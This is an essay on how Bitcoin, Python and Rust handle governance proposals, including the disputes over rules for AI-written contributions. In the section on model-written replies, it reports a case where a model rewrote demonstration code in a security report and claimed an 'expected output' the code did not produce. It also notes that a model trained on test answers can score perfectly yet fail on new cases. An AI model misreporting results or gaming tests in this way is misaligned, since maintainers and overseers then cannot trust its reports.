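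In March 2017 a pseudonymous developer called shaolinfry proposed BIP 148. Node operators who adopted it would reject every block that didn't signal for SegWit from 1 August. If enough exchanges and businesses did this, miners who held out would earn coins they couldn't spend there. In July miners adopted BIP 91, which had a threshold of 80% and made signalling for SegWit compulsory. SegWit took effect in August. BIP 148's contribution is hard to judge because a group of companies and miners had already agreed in May to activate SegWit as part of a deal on larger blocks.

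Taproot, which made complex payments cheaper and more private, met little opposition. Miners reached the 90% threshold in June 2021, and the new rules took effect in November.

### The BIP 110 split

Bitcoin users disagree about whether people should store images, text and other non-payment data on the chain. Version 30 of Bitcoin Core made this easier by raising the size limit for one type of data field. In October 2025 the pseudonymous contributor Ohm proposed restricting such data for about a year. The proposal, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025), became BIP 110. Its limits included 83 bytes for that data field and 34 bytes for most new output scripts, which set the conditions for spending a payment.

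Peter Todd, a longtime Bitcoin developer, replied with a transaction that contained the proposal's full text and complied with its limits. Jameson Lopp objected that the rules would make some existing coins unspendable. He also warned that an optional emergency procedure for activating the fork could let people spend the same coins twice. Greg Maxwell argued that people would evade any such limit. He wrote that if the problem was how data looked on a node operator's disk, developers could change the storage format without changing the network's rules.

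Ohm addressed some of these objections in a November redraft, which exempted existing coins, dropped the emergency procedure and removed a warning that anyone rejecting the fork might face "legal or moral consequences". He told Todd that the aim was to block the most commonly abused methods of storing data, not every possible one. That reasonably explains the proposal's scope, but it does little to answer Maxwell's point that people would switch to whatever methods remained.

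BIP 110's 55% threshold applied only to early activation. Even if signalling never reached it, nodes running the BIP 110 software would start rejecting blocks that didn't signal support at block 961,632, much as BIP 148 nodes were set to do. The network reached that block on 8 August 2026. Unlock Blockchain reported that miners had signalled support in 51 of the previous 2,016 blocks, or 2.53%.

This time miners didn't give in. BIP 110's supporters produced two blocks on their own chain before it nearly stalled. Dashjr, a leading supporter, maintains Bitcoin Knots, an alternative to Bitcoin Core. He estimated in a later proposal, *Draft BIP*, that the chain had about 0.15% of the mining power from before the split. Since Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, a new block would have taken four or five days on average and the next adjustment about 25 years.

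If both figures are right, only about a seventeenth of the computing power that had signalled support went on mining for BIP 110. Miners can signal for free, but they give up income from the main chain when they mine on a minority one.

At block 961,640, Dashjr's side switched to a mining algorithm that existing Bitcoin mining machines can't run. They also cut the number of calculations needed for the first block under the new algorithm by a factor of about four million. This was a hard fork, so a proposal to tighten Bitcoin's rules had become a separate network with different rules. Dashjr maintains that his chain is Bitcoin and that the one nearly all miners stayed on is an impostor, which he calls "Spamcoin". BIP 3 can't settle the dispute, because under BIP 3, BIPs don't define what Bitcoin is. BIP 110 had a number and public code, but most of the network didn't adopt it.

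### The AI rule enters the draft

No software enforces rules about how people write BIPs, so the rules depend on the editors. By autumn 2025 the editors were getting proposals from new accounts with no history of Bitcoin work, many apparently written by language models. After one such low-quality submission, the editor Jon Atack opened a pull request, *BIP3* (Atack, 2025), to add guidance on originality, quality and language models. Murch conceded that he had had to rethink his aim of sparing editors judgement calls, and he merged the change on 22 October.

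The new text required a BIP to be its authors' original work and of high quality, for example by not wasting the community's time. It banned AI-generated content ("No content may be generated by AI/LLMs") and required authors to "proactively disclose up-front any use" of such tools.

On 4 November, Murch asked the Bitcoin development mailing list to adopt all of BIP 3 (*Motion to Activate BIP 3*, 2025). More than 600 comments had accumulated on GitHub, and he saw no unaddressed objections. He mentioned the AI rule at the end of a list of recent changes and gave people until 2 December to respond. Within two weeks, most of the argument was about the AI rule.

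| Participant | Ban on AI-written text | Duty to disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Atack | Keep | Keep |
| Maxwell | Keep | Keep, or strengthen |
| Dashjr | Keep | Drop |
| Harding | Drop | Drop |
| Ruffing | Drop for now | Drop for now |
| Provoost | Replace with a rule on low effort | Replace with a rule on low effort |

### Arguments over the ban

David Harding, who writes technical documentation about Bitcoin, strongly disagreed with the change. He wrote that if he started a new BIP, he would have a model plan it, draft it from his notes and prototypes, and help him refine it, and then he would review every word. He thought such help would be even more useful to people who struggle with technical English or whose disabilities make typing difficult. BIP 3 already required high quality, so he considered a ban on one tool redundant and unfair to those who used it well.

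Maxwell didn't doubt that Harding could write a good BIP with or without AI, but he was concerned about the effect on submissions overall. He argued that good proposals need an expert with a good idea, so models would add few of them, while the number of poor ones would grow "astronomically". He had also noticed that people who couldn't have written a text themselves usually couldn't tell when the model was wrong, so he considered the tools harmless mainly for "those whose need is the least". In other projects, he had found that authors who relied on a model were the worst to deal with, because they answered criticism by pasting in more of its output.

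Harding asked for evidence that models would add so few good proposals. About ten years earlier, he had drafted what became BIP 125 because several developers wanted such a document and, he suspected, each hoped somebody else would write it. He pointed out that people can't count the BIPs that nobody got round to writing. This weakens Maxwell's claim about good proposals but not his claim about bad ones. Maxwell was also describing the models of 2025. Better models should make fewer errors that an inexperienced author would miss, but they also make it easier to submit many proposals quickly, which was Maxwell's other complaint.

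John Carvalho gave his own BIP 177, a proposal to display Bitcoin amounts without decimals, as an example. He had asked a model to write it, and he said its formatting was "total slop". Reviewers helped him fix it in private, and the payment apps Cash App and Square later supported the idea. Both sides could cite this case, because the network got a proposal that people use, but volunteers had to spend time repairing a draft that its author couldn't yet repair himself.

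Atack agreed with Maxwell, although copyright was a secondary concern for him. In *Motion to Activate BIP 3*, Atack (2025) explained that the rule's main purpose was to stop people wasting the editors' time. A few AI-generated fixes had been useful, but many were a waste of effort and "demotivating to deal with". He expected the editors to need automatic screening by language models, followed by human review. Bryan Bishop, another editor, thought the norm should be against wasting volunteers' time, whether a person or a model had produced the text. He added that anyone who wanted to help could give existing contributors credits to run models themselves.

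Harding also said that under a ban he would keep writing with AI and publish somewhere else, probably with fewer reviewers. The editors couldn't have stopped him, since nobody needs a BIP number to get software adopted. The ban would have saved the editors time but done little to keep AI-written specifications out of Bitcoin.

### Arguments over disclosure

Dashjr accepted the ban but thought disclosure was "too much" if a model hadn't written any of the content. Oghenovo Usiwoma asked why an author would add a label that led reviewers to ignore the proposal. Maxwell answered that people would eventually find out and then ignore all of that author's later submissions.

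Linux kernel developers later had nearly the same exchange about their disclosure tag. Maxwell's threat is more credible for BIPs than for small kernel patches, because a BIP's author has to defend it in public for months and will probably be found out if they paste in a chatbot's answers. The threat works poorly on people with throwaway accounts, who were causing much of the trouble.

Tim Ruffing, a cryptographer who supported the rest of BIP 3, made the most detailed criticism. He called the rule "low quality" because he couldn't tell what it required. He asked why authors had to disclose using models if models could write none of the content, and whether he would have to report that a model had summarised a co-author's email, even one about where to have lunch. He also asked whether an AI-written reference implementation would prevent anyone from publishing a BIP for that feature. The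 originality requirement seemed to him to forbid writing up an idea from someone else's research paper.

Atack replied the same day that authors should state in their pull request description whether and how they had used a model, and that "up-front" meant without being asked. He conceded that the rules were perhaps naive but said they helped editors handle these submissions. His reply was clearer than the rule, but authors would have had to follow the rule, not his reply, and Ruffing's questions about summaries and reference code remained open.

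Sjors Provoost, a Bitcoin Core developer, had suggested a simpler approach. Editors could ignore low-effort contributions, such as proposals written entirely by a model, "without a full reading". They could close these with the help of detection tools, and an author who thought this unfair could show evidence of effort, such as a conference talk or someone willing to vouch for them. If the editors received a copyright takedown demand, they could remove the text, then contest the claim or rewrite the text.

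Provoost's rule would save editors time without requiring authors to disclose AI use. It would also limit the harm from a detection tool's mistakes, at least for established developers, but newcomers have fewer people to vouch for them. Atack expected reputation and personal recommendations to matter more in any case, because editors no longer had time to read everything.

Mat Balez went further and advised reviewers to assume every author had used AI and to judge only the content. Disclosure would then be unnecessary, but editors would still have as many proposals to read.

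### The rule against BIP 3's own test

By 2 December Murch had concluded that prevailing opinion favored rolling back the AI rule. BIP 3's changelog dates the reversal to 9 December. Two days later reviewers were still revising the wording in *bip3* (2025), where Atack noticed that the draft deleted the high-quality requirement along with the AI rule. The final text kept that requirement, including the remark about wasting the community's time, but dropped the requirement for original work.

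Had Murch tried to keep the rule, it would probably have failed the test for rough consensus in BIP 3:

- **A month of discussion.** The mailing list first saw the rule in the motion of 4 November, so by 9 December people had had five weeks to discuss it. The rule just passes here. Ruffing complained that the original pull request had received little discussion, but an author can change a draft without rough consensus.
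- **Meaningful engagement.** At least a dozen people argued about the rule, some at length, so it passes easily.
- **No unaddressed substantiated objection.** The rule fails here. Maxwell had given Harding a serious answer but not the evidence he asked for. Atack had explained what he meant to Ruffing, but nobody had clarified the text.

Ruffing preferred to remove the rule rather than have Murch keep rewriting it to meet the objections, so that it wouldn't hold up the rest of BIP 3. He pointed out that the project could add AI rules later. He also noted that many people had endorsed BIP 3 before it included the rule, so their support couldn't count as support for the rule. Pieter Wuille, a longtime Bitcoin Core developer, backed BIP 3 on the condition that Murch remove the rule.

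Deleting the rule did not resolve Maxwell and Atack's concern about a flood of bad submissions. But BIP 2 had no AI rule, and under rough consensus the person proposing a change has to address objections to it. If BIP 2 had already banned AI-written text, Harding would have had to overcome Maxwell's objections to removing the ban, and the same discussion might have left it in place.

Melvin Carvalho had argued that an author shouldn't judge consensus on his own work. In *Follow-up regarding Motion to Activate BIP 3*, Murch listed nine people who had supported activation before the changes and three who endorsed the amended version, then asked others to judge whether there was consensus. BIP 3 took effect in January 2026. Murch told Spears that rough consensus was hard to measure because the process has no defined set of participants, though the signal "eventually became clear".

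Since the AI rule never took effect, nobody can say whether authors would have obeyed it. Editors can still reject AI-written proposals for poor quality, as Harding had suggested, but judging the text takes some of the time that Atack wanted to save.

### An editor removed in a day

The project applied its test much more loosely in August 2026. The day after the BIP 110 split, Murch moved to remove Dashjr as a BIP editor, accusing him of favouring BIP 110 by trying to assign it a number on Twitter before the mailing list had discussed it, and by merging an update within minutes. In *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors*, Dashjr (2026) called the accusations false and replied that Murch should be removed instead.

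Lopp said there was no formal policy for managing editors, but the others were not obliged to let Dashjr keep access he might abuse. Dashjr had lost that access about 26 hours after the motion, according to The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*.

BIP 3 lists the editors, and changing it requires rough consensus, including a month of discussion. Three people approved *process* (Murch, 2026), the pull request that deleted Dashjr's name from the list, and Murch wrote, "Looks like the Ayes had it." Atack merged it on the grounds that Dashjr had already lost his privileges and the list should reflect that.

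The editors had some reason to act quickly, since Dashjr could alter the archive while leading a rival network. But they could have suspended his access and still waited a month before changing the document. They had spent five weeks on one sentence about AI, but removing a colleague depended on who controlled access to the archive.

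## Python: conditional acceptance and the AI contribution guidelines

Unlike Bitcoin, Python has a central authority, the Steering Council, which can accept a proposal, attach conditions, and later withdraw its acceptance. The council has used this power on two risky changes to CPython, the standard implementation of the language. Volunteers wrote and revised the rules on AI-assisted contributions like any other page of documentation, without putting them through the council's process.

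### How Python got a council

From the first PEPs in 2000 until 2018, Guido van Rossum made the final decision on each PEP unless he delegated it. In 2018 he, Chris Angelico and Tim Peters proposed PEP 572, which lets a programmer store a value within an expression. The line `if (n := len(a)) > 10:` measures the length of a list, saves it as `n` and compares it with 10. Supporters wanted to avoid writing the same calculation twice. Opponents thought the new operator made code harder to read and added a second way to do something the language already did well.

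Van Rossum accepted PEP 572 and then, on 12 July 2018, resigned as leader without naming a successor. He told the core developers that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a PEP and find that so many people despised his decisions.

The core developers wrote seven competing plans, ranging from a new single leader to a system with neither a leader nor a council. In December 2018 they voted for PEP 8016, by Nathaniel Smith and Donald Stufft, who had aimed for a boring design. PEP 8016 became the basis of PEP 13, Python's governing document. Under PEP 13 the council should use its powers as little as possible and look for consensus before it votes. Van Rossum was one of the five members of the first council in 2019.

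If one Steering Council accepts a feature on conditions, a different one may have to decide whether the feature has met them, because councils change often. *PEP 8108* (Larson, 2026) schedules the latest vote for 2 to 16 December 2026. *Steering Council election* (van Kemenade, 2026) lists nine candidates, only two of whom have served before, so at least three of the next five members will be new.

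### What a PEP has to contain

An author from outside the core team needs a core developer as a sponsor. The author posts a draft on Python's forum, revises it and submits it to the council. PEP 1, the guide to the process, asks for these main sections:

- Abstract
- Motivation (why the change is worth making)
- Rationale (why the author chose this design)
- Specification
- Backwards Compatibility
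- Security Implications
- How to Teach This
- Reference Implementation
- Rejected Ideas
- Open Issues

PEP 1's security section requires less than the one in internet standards, because authors only have to describe security concerns if there are any. The IETF's rule has no close equivalent to the Rejected Ideas section, where the author must record what other people proposed and why the PEP doesn't do it.

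PEP 1 also allows provisional acceptance, which lets the council reject a feature even after it has appeared in a release. The council wrote its own acceptance terms for Python's riskiest recent change.

### Removing the global interpreter lock

CPython has a global interpreter lock. A thread (one of several tasks a program runs side by side) must hold the lock to execute Python code, so only one thread can run Python code at a time, even on a processor with many cores. In PEP 703, Sam Gross proposed making the lock optional, which would let a program run Python code on all the cores at once. But the lock also stops two threads from changing the same internal counter at once. Gross had to protect those counters in other ways, which slows down programs that use only one thread. Many packages written partly in C also relied on the lock.

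In July 2023, after a poll, Python's Steering Council announced in *A Steering Council notice about PEP 703* that it intended to accept the proposal, which would make Python's global interpreter lock optional. The council expected the version without the lock to become the only one, probably in five years or more. Developers soon began adding code for the change to the main branch, the shared copy from which Python makes its releases. In *Status of PEP 703 Making the Global Interpreter Lock Optional in CPython*, Victor Stinner asked whether the PEP had been accepted. He was told that the council was still working out the exact text.

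The Python Steering Council set out its terms in October, in *PEP 703 (Making the Global Interpreter Lock Optional in CPython) acceptance*. The new "free-threaded" build would start as an experiment, then become supported but optional, and finally become the default. The rollout had to be gradual and break as little as possible. The council kept the right to undo any or all of the change if it proved too disruptive.

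*PEP 779* (Wouters, Page and Gross, 2025) proposed the first criteria for moving Python's free-threaded build from experimental to supported. On average across pyperformance, Python's standard benchmark suite, the build could be at most 15% slower than the ordinary one and use at most 20% more memory. Python's release notes for version 3.14 put the slowdown at roughly 5–10%. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 703?* gives 10–15%, the top of which is right at the proposed limit.

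The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* programs' slowdown factors. A doubling and a halving of speed cancel out, which is sensible for ratios, but the mean can also hide a bad case. If one program in a set of 100 took twice as long and the rest didn't change, the mean slowdown would be 0.7%.

The Python Steering Council approved PEP 779 on 16 June 2025, again with conditions. The first concerned the interfaces that packages written in C use to work with Python, including a stable binary interface that would let package authors compile once for several Python versions. Python 3.15 introduced this binary interface for free-threaded builds in October 2026, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* (2026).

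Approval also made free-threading harder for the council to remove. Donghee Na wrote on the council's behalf that free-threading was now a supported option and that Python would not remove it "without following a proper deprecation schedule" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2023 the council could have dropped the whole project if it went badly, but from 2025 it had to give users notice first. It postponed the decision on whether to make free-threading the default.

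The limits in PEP 779 applied only to CPython itself. In the PEP's discussion, one participant objected that once Python called the build supported, users would loudly demand that every library support it too. Most library authors are unpaid, and some of the tools they needed weren't ready. Benchmarks can't measure the burden on these authors, who had no vote on the council's decision unless they were also core developers.

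### The just-in-time compiler

A just-in-time compiler, or JIT, translates the busiest parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. Brandt Bucher's experimental JIT went into CPython's main branch in early 2024, before it had a PEP. Bucher and Ostrowski (2024), in *PEP 744*, then set out when the JIT would stop being experimental:

- It gives a meaningful speed-up on at least one popular platform ("realistically, on the order of 5%").
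- People can build, distribute and deploy it with minimal disruption.
- The Steering Council decides that it is worth more to the community switched on than off.

At that point the JIT was about as fast as the existing interpreter and used 10–20% more memory. The conditions set no memory limit or deadline. The PEP was also "Informational", a type that doesn't need the council's acceptance, so nobody had formally agreed to the conditions.

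By June 2026 the JIT had passed the speed test, running on average 12.6% faster than the interpreter on a Mac, 7.3% and 6.9% faster on two Linux machines, and 4.7% faster on a Windows machine. The council still stopped its development that month.

In *An announcement from the Steering Council regarding the JIT project* (2026), the council asked for a full PEP that it could accept or reject, with commitments on long-term maintenance, compatibility with debuggers and other tools, and measurable targets with dates. Until it accepted a PEP, only bug and security fixes for the JIT could go into the main branch. If it hadn't accepted one within six months, the JIT code would have to be removed. The council took part of the blame, writing that it had "not been as strict" about the process as such a large change deserved.

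A JIT developer replied that the freeze forced the team to choose between a rushed discussion and stalled work. They had planned to write the PEP later in the year, when the speed-up would be larger. They asked for another month or two of development, because new volunteers might otherwise lose interest. Council members refused, partly so that people wouldn't have to debate the JIT while it was still changing.

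Someone else asked why the work couldn't continue in a fork. The developer answered that JIT changes often regenerate large amounts of the interpreter's code, and that keeping a fork in sync was feasible for full-time developers but not really for volunteers. Because a fork was not much of an alternative for this team, the council could put real pressure on them by closing one branch.

*PEP 836* (Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher, 2026) raised the required speedup to 20%. It proposed keeping the JIT in the main branch only if it made the free-threaded build at least that much faster by the first test version of Python 3.17. The JIT did not yet work safely with free-threading, so there was no measurement to compare with this target. On the ordinary build, the speedup averaged just under 8% across the four machines. Ostrowski, Jin and Bucher also admitted that they didn't have a good sense of whether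 the JIT helped large real-world programs, since they had mostly measured it with pyperformance.

In the forum discussion of *PEP 836*, a council member, writing personally, liked the 20% target but thought the PEP was at least two PEPs in one, because people could agree on what a supported JIT must achieve without agreeing on how to build it. The member also wanted separate figures for memory, start-up time and warm-up time, and pointed out that pyperformance over-represents one kind of program and includes a few "genuinely bad" benchmarks. The member wanted the targets to be aspirational, with the council of the day deciding whether the JIT had done well enough. This would keep a good feature from being rejected for narrowly missing a target. It would also make the targets less useful to the developers, who could meet one and still be refused, as had just happened with the 5% target.

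According to PaPoo's *Pythonの実験JITが消えるまでに起きたこと* (2026), the council gave its view on 21 September and found some of the answers weak. It had mainly wanted to know whether the experiment should continue in the main branch, but the PEP focused on what would make the JIT a supported feature. Testing of popular packages with the JIT was planned for around August 2028, and the council wanted it to start much earlier and run continuously.

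It also considered the security review insufficient. A JIT writes executable code while a program runs, so an attacker who can influence that code could take control of the program. In 2024 the authors had described their precautions and, as the template required, disclosed that they were not security experts. Nobody had supplied that expertise two years later. The 2026 PEP repeated most of the earlier text but added that automated testing had since found numerous bugs.

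On 19 October Ostrowski announced that the authors were withdrawing the PEP because they lacked the capacity to meet the council's high bar. *Python retira su JIT y el software libre pierde un atajo* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that the council had struck down the PEP, but formally the council never had to vote. The JIT is to be removed from the main branch (PyCoder's Weekly, *Issue #759*, 2026), and anyone may continue it elsewhere.

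Free-threading was more disruptive than the JIT, but it survived. Its developers had agreed on the stages of the change and how to withdraw it before most of the work was done, whereas the JIT's developers had to negotiate these terms after two years of work. Free-threading also offered users something that faster hardware would not, so the difference in process probably doesn't fully explain why it survived.

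### The same kind of gate for a model

Python could apply such conditions to an ML component, for example a small model that reads an error and suggests a fix. (Python already makes simple suggestions with hand-written rules.) The left-hand column below lists conditions that the PEPs or the council set for free-threading or the JIT, or that the JIT's developers proposed. The right-hand column illustrates how similar conditions might apply to the model. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has proposed these conditions.

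| Condition for free-threading or the JIT | Illustrative condition for a model |
|---|---|
| 20% faster on a set of benchmark programs | Suggests the right fix for 20% more of a set of failing programs than the current rules |
| At most 15% slower, with at most 20% more memory | Delays an error message by at most 50 milliseconds and adds at most 10 MB to the download |
| Programs give the same results with the JIT on or off | Fewer than 1 suggestion in 1,000 would delete data or disable a security check |
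| Distributors can build or verify the compiler's code templates themselves | Someone outside the team can retrain the model from published data and score within one percentage point |
| More than one active maintainer knows each part | At least two core developers can retrain it |
| Removal if the council accepts no PEP within six months | Removal if the council has not accepted it after two yearly releases |

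The third row is the hardest to apply to a model. A tester who finds one program that gives a different result under the JIT has found a bug. A model has no such exact standard, so its developers would have to agree on what counts as a harmful suggestion and then estimate how often it happens. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 random test cases with no harmful suggestions. The result would hold only for errors like the ones they tested.

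The first row also needs more care when applied to a model. If JIT developers tune their work to a public benchmark, the benchmark programs still run faster, but a model that has seen the test answers in training can get a perfect score and be useless on anything new. Somebody would have to keep the test cases private, which is awkward in a project that does nearly everything in public.

### The first AI guidance

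CPython's first guidance on AI was a short page called *Generative AI* in the developer's guide, which volunteers edit through ordinary pull requests. The page was not based on a PEP. It treated AI like any other tool and made contributors responsible for the result. In February 2025, GitHub user t4moxjc7 (2025) complained in *Bug* that the page seemed too permissive.

A year later Miguel Grinberg, who writes Python tutorials, complained that CPython had no clear policy on who could use language models for what. Hugo van Kemenade, posting as hugovk (2026), sent him a link to the page. Grinberg replied that he couldn't find contributing to CPython among the uses it mentioned. The page was evidently unclear, since an experienced Python developer could read it and not know whether it applied.

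### The case for a ban

Later in 2026 a forum user called ell1e started the thread *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* and suggested that Python ban AI-written code. The ban would have covered AI autocompletion and code suggested by an AI reviewer, though an AI could still describe a problem in words. Like QEMU's developers, ell1e was mainly worried about copying, and cited research that put the rate of copied output at 2% to 10%.

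Peters, the PEP 572 co-author, objected that one of the studies included prompts such as "Walnut allergy" and "Lemon meringue pie". Little original can be said about either, so the study's rate is weak evidence about patches to CPython. But neither side had a rate for code like CPython's.

Another participant asked whether, under a ban, maintainers would have to leave a bug alone if an AI review had suggested an obvious one-line fix, and whether an urgent security fix would have to wait. ell1e answered that someone could describe the problem to a programmer who hadn't seen the suggestion and have them fix it. That would work, but it would take a second volunteer's time on every such bug.

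One participant who opposed the ban said it would require a vote of the core developers, would probably divide them badly even if it passed, and would guarantee that contributors lied. Someone else supported the last point with two pilot studies by Anthropic, in which the company asked some people to write code without AI. In the first, with 39 junior software engineers, about a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the second, with 107 people and clearer instructions, about a quarter did.

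These figures show that an instruction alone doesn't stop people, though the problem may be smaller for Python. The participants were strangers doing a 30-minute task, whereas a regular contributor has a reputation to lose. But new contributors also have little reputation to lose, and the maintainers worried about them most. ell1e replied more generally that no policy is fully enforceable, but a rule can still reduce misbehaviour and make clear who is at fault.

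### Whether to encourage disclosure

Peters, who didn't want people to stop using AI, proposed an addition to the existing policy. He had asked the AI assistant Copilot to review the addition, and said he had accepted most of its rewordings. In the proposed text, he warned that a model's output can derive from copyrighted work even if it looks nothing like the original. He reminded contributors that they must have the right to license everything they submit, and asked them to mark any part that an AI tool had materially influenced.

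Peters argued that a comment such as "mostly written by Claude" would show an experienced reviewer where to look for licence problems. He thought a ban, or even a stigma, would lead people to hide their use of AI. He was thinking of well-meaning beginners, and gave an example from before language models. A contributor had copied code from glibc, a widely used C library under a stricter licence than Python's, and said so in a comment in the patch. Peters doubted that anyone would have noticed the copying otherwise. The contributor hadn't known better, and later became a core developer.

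Łukasz Langa, a core developer, called the proposal "wishful thinking". He wrote that reviewers can't trust people to disclose AI use and must now assume that every pull request involves it. Ruling it out would require closing the project to outsiders and checking the core developers' own tools, which he considered unreasonable. He was already reviewing every patch as possibly hostile because of earlier attacks on open source unrelated to AI.

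Langa was right that reviewers can learn almost nothing from a missing label, as the Linux kernel's experience with its disclosure tag suggests. But Peters wasn't relying on missing labels. He replied that he wanted to build a culture through "moral suasion and social norms" and wasn't aiming at bad actors. Under his proposal, reviewers would benefit from any labels contributors added and be no worse off without them, as long as they checked unlabeled contributions as carefully as before.

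A more serious problem is deciding what a reviewer should do after reading the label. Peters promised "additional scrutiny" in his text, and ell1e asked whether that meant running every passage through a plagiarism checker. Peters agreed that there was "no truly effective solution in sight". He had started asking Copilot about suspicious pull requests and found it better than most people at spotting AI-written text. But a reviewer looking for a licence violation needs to find the original, and another participant thought commercial models were poor at that and perhaps trained to avoid linking to some open source code. CPython also had more than 2,000 open pull requests, so spending longer on one delayed others.

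Peters wrote that he knew of no AI-enabled licence violations in CPython. This is weak evidence that none exist, because he also expected the code to contain undiscovered violations from before language models, and nobody was searching for them.

The case that worried people most was chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's character encoding. Its licence, the LGPL, requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Somebody used Claude to rewrite the whole library and published the result under the much looser MIT licence. Peters thought this was plainly wrong, although it involved no word-for-word copying and nobody had tested it in court. The person had been completely open about using AI, so a disclosure rule would have changed nothing. Peters added that no core developer would merge such a rewrite into Python, whatever the policy.

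### Replies written by a model

A maintainer of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, objected more to AI-written conversation than to AI-written code. The maintainer said that reviewing some pull requests now felt like "prompting a broken AI agent". The reviewer comments, the contributor feeds a garbled version of the comment to a model, and more odd text comes back. The maintainer preferred contributors' own broken English to polished AI replies, because a reader can't tell which parts of a polished reply the contributor understands.

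Peters described a similar case from Python's private security list. A user thought they had found a memory bug and had a model help write the report. The model rewrote parts of the code meant to demonstrate the bug. The report included a section on the "expected output", which would have confirmed a security hole, but the code didn't produce that output. The developers found out that a model was involved only because the user eventually told them.

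### The updated guidelines

CPython's developers later replaced the old page after a long discussion of the pull request. The new rules apply to every repository in Python's GitHub organisation, according to the announcement, *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*. *Guidelines for using AI tools*, in the Python Developer's Guide, requires contributors to review AI output in detail before submitting it. Maintainers also expect contributors to explain their changes in their own words. Contributors may not alter or bypass an existing test just to make it pass. Maintainers can close unproductive issues and pull requests, whether or not AI was involved, and may block people who keep opening them.

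Under the guidelines, disclosure of AI use is "appreciated, while not required". An earlier draft told contributors to disclose it, but the developers softened this during review. Peters therefore got the encouragement he had asked for but not his warning about copyright. The guidelines don't mention copyright, so a beginner like the one who copied from glibc would learn nothing from them about licences.

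The requirement to explain a change is much easier to check than disclosure, since a reviewer only has to ask a question and read the answer. A contributor can have a model write the answer, but will probably struggle with follow-up questions. The guidelines partly weaken this check by listing help with "writing comments, especially in a non-native language" among the acceptable uses. If that includes comments in a review discussion, it permits what the SymPy maintainer had complained about.

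### Why the AI rule had no PEP

The AI rules could have gone through the council as a Process PEP, but they needed formal review less than a language feature does. Anyone can propose an edit to a guideline at any time, so it is easier to change than a released feature, whose removal breaks programs that depend on it. The new page also added little to maintainers' powers, since they could already close bad pull requests. A ban would have been a bigger step, and one participant in the thread thought it would need a vote of the core developers.

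The informal route was quicker and avoided a vote that might have divided the core developers. It also suited a subject that changes fast. One reviewer of the guidelines argued against discouraging particular uses of AI because such advice would soon be outdated. The announcement called the guidelines "not a final word".

The guidelines were not written as a PEP, which would have needed a Rejected Ideas section explaining why Python didn't adopt a ban or a copyright warning. Anyone who wants to propose either one has to look for the reasons in a very long forum thread, which also contains pasted chatbot answers and arguments about the future of copyright. The guidelines set no review date and no measure of success, such as how many pull requests maintainers close as unproductive. Nobody has published figures on whether contributors follow them.

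If a court ruling or a discovery of copied code changed the minds of Python's developers, they could rewrite the guidelines in a day. But they would still have all the AI-assisted code they had accepted in the meantime, much of it probably unlabeled.

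## Rust: turning a contribution policy into an RFC

Python's developers kept their AI guidelines out of the formal proposal process. In Rust, a member of the Leadership Council drafted two versions of an AI policy for the equivalent RFC process and withdrew both in May 2026. Five Rust teams have since adopted a stricter policy for the main code repository, but as of December 2026, Rust has no project-wide AI policy.

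### From pull request to final comment

Until 2014, Rust's developers added features in what the Rust Project's *RFC 0002* called a "freewheeling way". That had worked for a young language, but they now wanted everyone affected to have confidence in where Rust was heading. In an RFC, the author sets out a change and the team responsible for that area decides on it. The steps below draw on the Rust Project's *FCP decisions*, the language team's guide, and on *Proposal for a staged RFC process*, from 2018:

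1. The author, who doesn't have to belong to the project, submits the text as a pull request.
2. People discuss it there, and the author decides what to revise.
3. Once the arguments are clear, a team member proposes to merge, close or postpone the RFC. A program called rfcbot then posts a checkbox for each member of the team.
4. A majority must tick their boxes, with at most two boxes left empty. On a team of nine, that means seven approvals.
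5. A member who objects can register a named concern, which blocks the decision until someone resolves it.
6. A final comment period of ten days gives everyone a last chance to raise a new argument.

One core team made the final decision on every RFC until 2015, when the Rust Project added subteams for particular areas. By 2016 the project was merging about two RFCs a week (Turon, 2016, *Refining Rust's RFCs*). The subteams decided them in video meetings that often ran out of time, and members then had to make sure their reasons also appeared in the public thread. Checkboxes let them decide in the thread itself.

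Blocking concerns took longer to fix, because one member could hold up everyone else. In April 2026 the language team changed its rules so that someone other than the objector can propose an answer to a concern. The answer must summarise the concern well enough for the objector to confirm "yes, you understood me", and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. The team then signs off on the answer, and a member can block it only if a second member agrees. This resembles the IETF's rough consensus, except that the team, rather than a chair, judges whether an objection has been answered. The new rules cover only the language team, not the Leadership Council, which received the AI drafts.

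### What members thought of AI

On 6 February 2026 the Rust project began collecting members' views on AI in a shared document. Niko Matsakis summarised them in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers* and warned that the project had no coherent position.

Complaints about reviewing were common. Jieyou Xu, like the SymPy maintainer, complained about contributors who answer reviewers with a model's output, which Xu called "incredibly frustrating". The contributor lcnr wrote that nearly all the ways of detecting effort no longer worked because of models, so reviewers were mentoring the wrong people. Members disagreed much more about whether to use AI at all. Some objected to its energy use or to training on other people's work, while Matsakis felt "empowered" by it. Copyright, the basis of QEMU's ban, also worried some members, but the Rust Foundation's lawyers had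 no significant concerns about accepting AI-generated code.

The summary probably misses some opinions on both sides. In private, several people had told Matsakis that they were reluctant to discuss their AI use publicly, and others had told him that pressure from their employers kept them from criticising AI.

### RFC 3936: "be present"

Rust's main repository, rust-lang/rust, which holds the compiler and standard library, already had a stopgap rule that let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests. On 25 March, traviscross (2026), in *Add be present contribution policy*, proposed a project-wide ban on "low-effort contributions". The text was about 30 lines long, and he asked for the council's sign-off the same day.

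The next day, Jakub Beránek registered a concern called "needs-discussion". Another member, m-ou-se, then cancelled the sign-off, saying that a final comment period is for confirming a consensus people already expect. Matsakis thought traviscross was in a difficult position, because colleagues who had complained that he was holding up a policy now said he was moving too fast.

Beránek also disliked the term "low-effort", since fixing a typo takes little effort and is still useful. The revised draft instead asked contributors to "be present" in their work, whatever tools they used, so a careless patch written by hand would break the rule too. Contributors owed reviewers *effort* (care in proportion to what they were asking of the reviewer), *accountability* (checking the work and being able to explain it) and *compassion* (listening and replying kindly).

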